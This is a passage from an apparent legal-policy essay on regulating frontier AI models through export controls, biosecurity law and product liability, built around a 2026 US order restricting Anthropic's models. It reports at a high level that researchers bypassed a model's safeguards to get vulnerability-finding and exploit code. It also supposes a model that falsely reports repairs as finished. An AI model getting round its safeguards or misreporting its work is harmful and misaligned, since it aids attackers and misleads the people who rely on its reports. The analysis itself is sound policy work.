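Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign person access to it, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

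Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for something, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to restrict dealings with specific counterparties, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to civilians from countries outside that group, such as Norway.

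The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

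The administration and Anthropic disagreed about what had prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns.

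Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Using the Amazon technique, Fable had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the demonstration task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Commerce had no power to switch off, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, the order denied foreign attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against it.

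Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, put twelve questions to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department names an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the control lifted.

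They asked for answers by 26 June. That day, Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the control on Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The control on Fable stayed in place.

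Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Its restricted access may partly explain why, though the sequence is strange if safeguards were the government's main concern. Officials could approve Mythos users by name, but not users of Fable, which Anthropic described as a model for hundreds of millions of people. The order had covered Mythos despite its restricted access, even though the bypass concerned Fable. Still, having fewer users probably made an exemption for Mythos easier to write.

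Commerce lifted the control on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to three conditions: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the control if the company broke these conditions or if circumstances changed. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" after seeing a foreign government switch off a service their countries used.

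Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it stopped harmless coding requests more often too. The company promised designated government partners early access to future models with significant new abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It was still consulting officials about which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but it left Anthropic with continuing commitments on testing and reporting that don't appear in the export rules.

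### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

Nobody outside Anthropic received the weights of Fable or Mythos. Users sent prompts to a server and read the replies. If that isn't an export or a release, it is hard to see what Commerce had the power to license, at least for ordinary users.

The Harvard essay makes a strong case that letting someone abroad use a model like Fable does not export the model. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS's own guidance is that potential access to technology does not count as a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service. If these positions apply to AI models, a student in Berlin who asks Fable a question imports only the answer, not the model.

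Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But programmers can, with effort, recover source code from object code, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The Harvard essay infers that ordinary use shouldn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously recover the technology. Distillation might justify blocking a customer who sends millions of suspicious prompts, but it's a poor reason to block all foreign nationals.

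Rozenshtein's better argument for the government concerns the model's answers. If an American engineer emails a foreign client instructions for building equipment on the BIS list, the email can be an export of technology. It would be odd if the same instructions were exempt because a model had written them. Since the EAR cover some items used in cyberattacks, some of a model's answers may well count as technology.

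This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with listed items, and many repeat published material, which the rules don't cover. A ban on all foreign use makes sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. Whether they could was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also applied to the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone make.

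Reddie argues from policy rather than the text of the rules that a hosted model sends access to a capability across the border, and that a foreign intelligence service may care little whether it has the file if it can use the model every day. That seems right, and it explains why officials wanted to act, but it doesn't show that Congress gave them this power. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia do cover some cloud services, but they depend on a different statute, which has its own exception for "informational materials".

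The exclusion for published software further complicates the government's position. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion because Fable was so widely available. On the usual reading this argument seems weak, since Anthropic offered the public a service and kept the software secret. But if Commerce insists that using Fable amounts to receiving the software, then Anthropic had arguably offered the software to the public, and the exclusion starts to look relevant. The same argument would not help Mythos, which only selected partners could use, so restricting access would again have left a model more exposed to control.

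In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein treats the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. If enacted, it would apply only to controlled technology, so Commerce would still have to put a model under export control before it could require licences for remote use.

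A court nearly had to decide these questions when Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

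Legion dropped the case after Fable came back, so there is no ruling. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers complained that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The textual arguments against the June order look stronger than those for it. But a lawsuit takes months, and a developer that gets such a letter has to decide within hours whether to risk criminal penalties.

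### Staged release at the government's request

Staged release began as something developers chose for themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In June 2026 the US government started asking for it.

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order also gives the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

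The order's 30 days come before partner access, but news reports often described them as a review before public release. For example, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, referred to vetting for up to a month before models reach the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners' early access can last. A developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to partners indefinitely. The order also sets no date or test for public access.

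The order includes a disclaimer that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the disclaimer to a fight inside the president's circle. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of government access, and the White House called off a signing ceremony after Sacks and other technology leaders objected.

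Tillipman thinks the disclaimer can be sincere and still have little effect, because the government is also a huge customer. An agency buying AI services can prefer bidders whose models have gone through the framework, and that preference can later become a requirement. Other federal schemes have developed this way. FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them. A contractor can impose the same requirements on its suppliers, so a developer may face them without signing a government contract. The NSA's designation also doesn't depend on the developer requesting it.

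The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration declined to publish it. A developer outside the process therefore can't read the terms it is supposed to volunteer for. That makes the framework hard to assess and gives an advantage to companies already in talks with officials.

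OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Commerce let some partners back into Mythos, OpenAI instead began a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. The law firm Steptoe put the number of approved organisations at about 20. The list was not public, and other organisations could not apply. OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, the administration gave the company a "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

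The delay was short and OpenAI had agreed to it, but critics still see a licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the action against Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 preview together let the president decide who gets a model and when, without a statute. It worries that officials could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June letter the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) objects that such limits could hand sales to Chinese rivals.

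The government responds that it has no licensing system. The order is voluntary by its terms, and Lutnick relied on export powers that Commerce already claimed. According to Sacks, officials used those powers only after Anthropic refused a request. Some critics agree that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done something similar, and Anthropic said on the day of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

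The government is right that no statute or regulation requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. But two weeks before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI had seen what happened to a competitor that turned down a request, and it would have been reckless to treat the next request as optional. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would give some of this power a legal basis. For now, a developer may be expected to restrict access on terms it learns in private, and doing so doesn't excuse it from testing or reporting.

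### Larch and its foreign users

Larch's developer has foreign engineers, so the export rules matter from the first step. Engineers who only ask Larch to write code are in much the same position as customers, but those who handle its weights probably receive technology under those rules. The company needs no special licence for most of them today, because BIS isn't enforcing any list entry for weights. A letter like Lutnick's could quickly change that and shut out the engineers who know how to repair Larch's safeguards.

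At the second step, 20 outside groups study Larch on the company's servers. If a group in Zurich sends prompts and reads answers, the company can argue that it has exported nothing, but that argument is much weaker if the company lets the group examine the weights. The groups' findings can qualify as fundamental research if the company hasn't kept a right to stop them from publishing.

Larch finds flaws that human experts miss, so the NSA's director might well designate it a covered frontier model. The government would then expect access for up to 30 days before the 50 companies get theirs, and it might want a say in choosing those companies. Larch's developer could decline, but it probably won't if it also hopes to sell Larch to federal agencies.

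Once anyone can open an account, the company no longer knows the nationality of most of its users. This is not a problem as long as BIS treats hosted access as a service. But if Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, the company will have to check everyone's nationality or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Larch. It would help to plan for this before launch, perhaps by keeping verified American customers on a separate system.

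Publishing the weights would take Larch outside the EAR. The company would need no licence, even though foreign engineers, laboratories in Zurich and hostile intelligence services could all download the model. Commerce might try to prevent publication by sending the company a letter before the upload, since a later letter could not recover copies already downloaded. The company would then have a serious First Amendment argument.

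## Biosecurity: duties that begin with possession

American law requires a laboratory that has anthrax bacteria to hold a government certificate, submit its staff to security checks, plan against burglary and report a missing vial at once, even if it keeps the bacteria in a locked freezer and never sends a sample to anyone. These duties arise because the laboratory has the bacteria, so biosecurity law is the closest precedent for the idea that a developer can owe something for a dangerous model it shares with no one.

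Congress first regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens and later their possession. After a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, a 1996 law required laboratories to register if they shipped or received certain pathogens. Laboratories that only kept old stocks didn't have to report them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, and a 2002 law extended the controls to possession. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the spores came from a building that very few people could enter, and a law about shipments would not have helped prevent the attacks.

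### What a laboratory owes for keeping a pathogen

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin, that the US government has listed as potential severe threats to people, animals or plants. Under *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. A laboratory must follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, even those it does not have in stock, so its duties can begin before possession.

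Most of the other duties appear in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*. Each person with access needs individual approval after a security check by the Attorney General. Anyone who could get hold of the agent counts as having access, even if they never do so. Export regulators, by contrast, don't count potential access to technology as a release.

The laboratory must also write a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan, and test them with drills or exercises at least once a year. It must keep an inventory and record who enters. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, it needs at least three security barriers and must keep assessing whether its staff are suitable. Government inspectors can arrive without notice. If an agent goes missing, the laboratory must report the loss immediately, even if the agent has since been found. It must also report any release that exposes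 a worker or escapes primary containment.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, reported that 230 organisations were registered in 2024 and that inspectors made 196 visits. That year, 8,902 people had active security checks, and the programme denied access to 18. Laboratories reported 273 releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside the laboratory. They reported no thefts and nine losses, eight of which turned out to be record-keeping problems. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

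These are the regulator's own figures, and a laboratory can report only the accidents it notices. Officials still learned of 273 accidents, mostly minor, in buildings closed to the public. Without a duty to report, officials would probably have heard of very few.

A scientist can keep small amounts of certain toxins without registering, but before passing any on must document the recipient and why they need it. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register either, but it must keep the sample secure, report what it found and, usually within seven days, destroy the agent or transfer it to a registered laboratory. The government can exclude a weakened strain from the rules, but the exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence. No exemption applies merely because a laboratory has a small staff or refuses to share.

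### Biosafety levels

The select agent rules require precautions in proportion to the risk. Laboratories choose those precautions using four biosafety levels, each of which adds requirements to the level below.

| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Basic good practice on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that pose a moderate hazard | Protective clothing, limits on entry during work, enclosed cabinets for procedures that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
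| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled | Controlled entry at all times, air that flows inward, cabinets for all open work |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal microbes, many without a vaccine or treatment | An isolated facility with full-body suits or sealed cabinets |

A laboratory may handle the same microbe at different biosafety levels, depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. For example, testing one blood sample for a virus is less risky than growing the virus in bulk. The standard manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory because its editors didn't think one document could foresee every combination of risks.

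Restricting entry is one of a laboratory's precautions, and it doesn't excuse the laboratory from the others, such as using a safety cabinet. As the hazard rises, the laboratory admits fewer people and also needs better airflow, equipment and training.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has its own laboratory rules that mostly concern engineered genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* proposes extending them to all biohazards while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work. The proposed changes include a required template for reporting accidents. The deadline for public comments was 19 October, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026).

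### The H5N1 papers

Even when containment is safe, scientists still have to decide what they should do with their results. This is the problem of dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

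In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Vetted scientists with a good reason would get the full versions, an arrangement similar to research access to an AI model.

The plan lasted about three months. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, flu experts concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. They couldn't say who would keep the full papers, who would choose the recipients, or how to stop a recipient from passing them on. Health officials in countries with outbreaks also wanted to know which mutations to look for. American export law was another obstacle, because its exclusion for published research might not cover a paper that circulated in private. In March the board reviewed revised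 versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June.

The Dutch government had told Fouchier that sending the paper to *Science* required an export licence under EU rules on dual-use goods. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. Erasmus challenged the requirement, but in 2013 a court in Haarlem upheld it, ruling that the exception for basic scientific research didn't apply. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the licence had been required.

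Under the board's plan, vetted readers would have needed the text itself, and any of them could have leaked it. A hosted AI model doesn't have that weakness. But the questions of who chooses the recipients and on what grounds are just as hard for a model, and in 2012 nobody had answered them before the papers were finished.

### Review before the experiment

The US government responded by intervening earlier, before anyone had a dangerous result to publish. Its first policy on dual-use research, in March 2012, covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it gave universities a role in reviewing such research and paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 a federal review panel replaced the pause. According to Reason magazine (2025), critics complain that the panel reviewed only a handful of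 experiments and allowed almost all of them.

The Biden administration combined these rules into a new policy in May 2024. Its first category was dual-use research of concern. Its second, work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, needed an extra review by a federal department. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety staff, who would have had to carry out the policy, viewed it and its rapid withdrawal.

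The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it spread more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. It also prohibits federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern".

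If an experiment might fall under the ban, the scientist and a committee at their institution assess its risks and benefits, and a single federal body then reviews it before funding begins. Scientists must keep checking whether the ban applies as they work. If a project may have come under it, they have to stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

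The controls on publication are weaker. A project's risk plan can require scientists to notify a journal before they submit a paper, and the policy suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual. After the H5N1 dispute, it makes sense to focus mainly on the period before the experiment.

Parts of the system are not yet in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects NIH has flagged will stay paused until the agency's own guidance is ready. Agencies had until mid-November to publish guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the pause covers 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

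The earlier rules depended largely on lists of pathogens. The new policy is based instead on an experiment's possible consequences, as Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes this as replacing several subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". Many scientists dispute that the standard is clear. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to deter infectious disease research in general. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less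 prepared for the next outbreak.

The policy also has a large gap because it is a condition of federal funding. It only "strongly encourages" companies that take no federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and it notes that stopping such research everywhere would need a new statute. The select agent rules do bind private companies, but only for agents on the list. A privately funded laboratory could therefore do worrying work on an unlisted virus and owe much less than a federally funded university doing the same work.

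### AI models and biological data

The 2026 policy's prohibitions mostly don't cover purely computational research. A scientist may use a model to design a new biological agent, but the policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. So for now, developers make most decisions about access to their biological models.

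A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences much as a chatbot generates text. Its developers published the weights, but they had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, from the training data. As they intended, the model performed poorly on such viruses. Later in 2025, Black and colleagues reported that further training on the missing kind of data restored part of the ability. The exclusion still helps, since anyone seeking to misuse the model has to find the missing data and know how to use it, but the developers can't enforce it after release.

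EvolutionaryScale, which builds models of proteins, combined this method with access levels. It published a small version of its model ESM3, trained without viral sequences or sequences from select agents, and offered larger versions as a hosted service. The company thus used the list of select agents, which Congress had wanted for controlling stored samples, to filter training data.

Developers of general-purpose models have tried vetting users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give approved customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, has proposed that developers of biological tools match their checks on users to the risk of each tool. But the research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

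Other proposals concern training data, because a model that wasn't trained on the relevant measurements is unlikely to predict them well. In March 2025 the US National Academies recommended that the government watch for new datasets that could give biological models worrying abilities. In February 2026 researchers from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*, modelled on the biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. Stricter levels would cover the small share that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous, and approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data on secure computers.

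Scientists are used to similar controls on patients' genetic records, which NIH shares only with approved researchers. Experience with Evo 2 suggests that controls on data work best when they start before the data is public. But scientists would need to recognise sensitive data when they produce it, and an overly cautious committee could slow vaccine research.

### How far the comparison with pathogens goes

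AI developers have used the comparison themselves. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. It first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. That level required stronger protection of the weights against theft and measures to stop users from getting help with weapons. Protecting the weights makes sense even if a model has no outside users, just as a laboratory needs to lock up its pathogens even if it has no visitors.

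Anthropic applied the third level to Opus 4 as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need that level, but it could no longer rule this out. A laboratory can check the list to see whether it owes anything for holding Ebola virus, but a developer has to test its model for dangerous abilities, and testers may ask the wrong questions or give up too early.

In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Regulators later proposed requiring anyone who discovers select agents to report them (Federal Register, 2024). Laboratories rarely find pathogens they did not know they had, but a developer may often have a model for weeks before learning what it can do. An AI law whose duties begin with possession would therefore need to start with a duty to test, because a developer could otherwise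 avoid the other duties by not testing.

A list of dangerous models would also be out of date almost immediately. The new research policy has moved away from lists, but Lipsitch's complaint points to a difficulty with what replaces them. If the test is whether something "could" have terrible consequences, honest people will disagree about whether it applies to them.

Containment is harder for models than for pathogens. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it might reveal a missing vial. The thief also gets a perfect copy, whereas a stolen pathogen is of little use to someone without the skill to keep it alive. A model in internal use runs all day, often with access to other computers, while a pathogen in a freezer is inactive. However, a virus can infect a careless technician and spread by itself, and running a stolen frontier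 model takes a lot of expensive hardware. On balance, these differences seem to call for more security around an unreleased model than the analogy alone would suggest.

The best objection is that the select agent rules control material, not knowledge. They cover DNA that can produce a listed virus, but not a computer file containing its sequence. They also don't require a virologist to register for knowing how Ebola works, and Larch may look more like the virologist than like a vial of the virus. The H5N1 dispute shows how reluctant governments are to keep scientific information from the public, even when it concerns a frightening virus.

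Still, unlike a virologist, a model can be copied overnight and put to work for a million strangers, and a company can secure the file without censoring anyone. The objection is much stronger against a rule that forbids people from having or publishing a model than against duties to test it, guard it and report a theft.

A rule that applied only to the companies holding frontier models' weights would cover far fewer organisations than the 230 that register for select agents, so cost is a weaker objection to it than to a rule that covered every user. Frontier models have so many harmless uses that checking every user as if they were handling anthrax would be absurd.

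### Larch and the virologists

Larch gives expert help in virology, but it isn't a select agent, so its developer doesn't need to register it at any of the five steps. While only the company's engineers use it, American biosecurity law imposes almost no duties on them. If the company opened a laboratory and ordered a listed virus to check Larch's advice, it would need a certificate before the virus arrived.

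One of the 20 outside research groups might be at a university with federal funding. If it used Larch to design a change to a virus and applied for a grant to make the change, the university would have to review the plan under the 2026 policy. Larch's developer would owe nothing under that policy for supplying the design, and that would still be true when the 50 companies get access. Any company that takes no federal money could make such a change without the review, as long as it doesn't work with listed agents.

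When Larch opens to the public, the company can block risky virology questions and let approved scientists use a less restricted version. The company would then have to answer the questions the H5N1 plan failed on, such as who counts as a legitimate virologist. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the blocks.

A law that treated Larch as a pathogen would reverse this pattern. The company would owe most of its duties from the first step: registration, security checks on everyone who could reach the weights, unannounced inspections and immediate reports of theft. It could never take the fifth step, because a laboratory may transfer a select agent only to a recipient registered to have it.

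## Product liability: supply to a user as the condition

Product liability law makes companies pay when their defective goods injure someone. Liability depends on supplying the product to somebody, so a manufacturer owes almost nothing under this law for a machine it keeps in its workshop, whereas a laboratory owes duties even for a virus it keeps in a freezer. Restricting access to a model should therefore reduce what its developer owes more under product liability law than under copyright or export law.

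The modern American rule comes from Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963). William Greenman's wife gave him a combined saw, drill and lathe. While he was using the lathe, a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable, so Greenman had to prove only that a defect in the tool had injured him, not that the manufacturer had been careless. The court wanted companies that put defective products on the market to bear the cost of the injuries, because the people who get hurt can't protect themselves.

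### Three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American case law that many judges follow, describes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. A hosted model might have one if a configuration error left a server running without its safety filter. The maker is liable however careful it was.
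- A design defect affects every copy. The injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Most complaints about chatbots concern design and warnings. Even under strict liability, the jury in these cases has to decide what would have been reasonable. California also lets claimants win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

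### When a product counts as distributed

Strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The usual reasons are that customers can't inspect what they buy, and that a seller can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. Both reasons largely depend on there being customers. Bystanders can also sue under strict liability once a company has distributed a product. A bystander injured by a machine that was never distributed is just as helpless, but has to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

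In California, an employer's liability for injuring an employee with a defective product can depend on whether it distributed that product. Injured employees normally receive workers' compensation and can't sue their employer. They can sue over a defective product the employer made, but only if the employer sold, leased or otherwise transferred it to an independent third party, which then provided it for the employee's use. An engineer hurt by a prototype that the employer never transferred can't sue under this exception.

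Lending a product to outside testers may not count as distribution either. In Armstrong Rubber v. Urquidez (1978), a driver died after a tyre blew out during a test at a proving ground. Armstrong had supplied the tyre to the testing company. The Texas Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because Armstrong hadn't released the tyre to the consuming public. Research access to a model looks similar if evaluators get it only to find its faults. But courts in other states don't have to follow Texas, and the comparison is weaker if the developer uses early access to win customers.

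The Restatement's strict liability rules also cover products that a business gives away to promote their use, so a developer can't avoid them just by calling its public chatbot a free test version.

Trials with consenting participants are harder to classify. For experimental drugs, an earlier version of the Restatement suggested that a maker isn't strictly liable for an unavoidable risk if it prepared the drug properly and gave a proper warning. But federal rules forbid consent forms that make trial participants waive their legal rights, and under the Restatement a waiver doesn't bar a claim for personal injury from a new product. A company testing an AI therapist could use a consent form to explain the risks, which might defeat a claim that it failed to warn participants. The form wouldn't excuse a bad design, and it wouldn't bind people who hadn't signed it, such as a participant's neighbour.

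### Selling to experts

A seller usually has to give an expert fewer warnings than a beginner. In Johnson v. American Standard (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said he had become ill from a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer didn't have to warn him, because trained technicians knew or should have known about the danger. This rule, called the sophisticated user doctrine, depends on what people in the trade should know, so the manufacturer didn't have to prove that this technician knew of the danger.

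The doctrine would help a developer that gives a model only to security engineers, who don't need to be warned that attackers can misuse a software flaw. It would help much less with faults specific to the model. If the developer's tests show that the model sometimes reports a repair as finished when it isn't, an engineer couldn't know that from experience in the trade. The developer may owe a small expert group fewer basic warnings but more detailed technical ones.

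A related rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, applies mainly to prescription drugs. Under it, the manufacturer warns the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to prescribe. In Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule to a contraceptive that its maker had advertised directly to women. A developer that supplies a diagnostic model to hospitals might rely on doctors to explain the model's limits, but would have trouble doing so if it also advertised to patients.

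A supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass warnings on. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or know that the buyer is already aware of the danger, and must also have good reason to trust the buyer to tell others. A partner that builds a consumer app on a frontier model is in a position similar to the buyer's, and the developer can't assume that the partner's customers will see a technical report.

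None of these doctrines removes the duty to design a product safely. Under the Restatement, a maker that could reasonably remove a danger generally can't just warn about it instead. Experts make mistakes despite warnings, and the person hurt may be someone the warning never reached, such as a patient at a hospital where only the programmers were warned.

A buyer's expertise can still affect whether a design counts as safe. In Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999), a reversing bus hit a school bus driver in a parking yard. The bus company had chosen not to buy an optional alarm. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer understood the product, knew the alarm was available, and was in a good position to weigh the risk in its own yard. A developer could make the same argument about a model it supplies to partners with fewer safeguards, such as Claude Mythos 5.2.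 The argument would be convincing if the partner were a bank testing its own software in isolation. It would be much less convincing if the model could damage strangers' computers, because the bank is in no position to weigh that risk for them.

Selling to businesses also reduces a developer's exposure, because strict liability generally doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses. It covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product. If a model ruins a partner's quarterly accounts, the partner will probably have to recover its losses under its contract with the developer.

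### Chatbots as products in American courts

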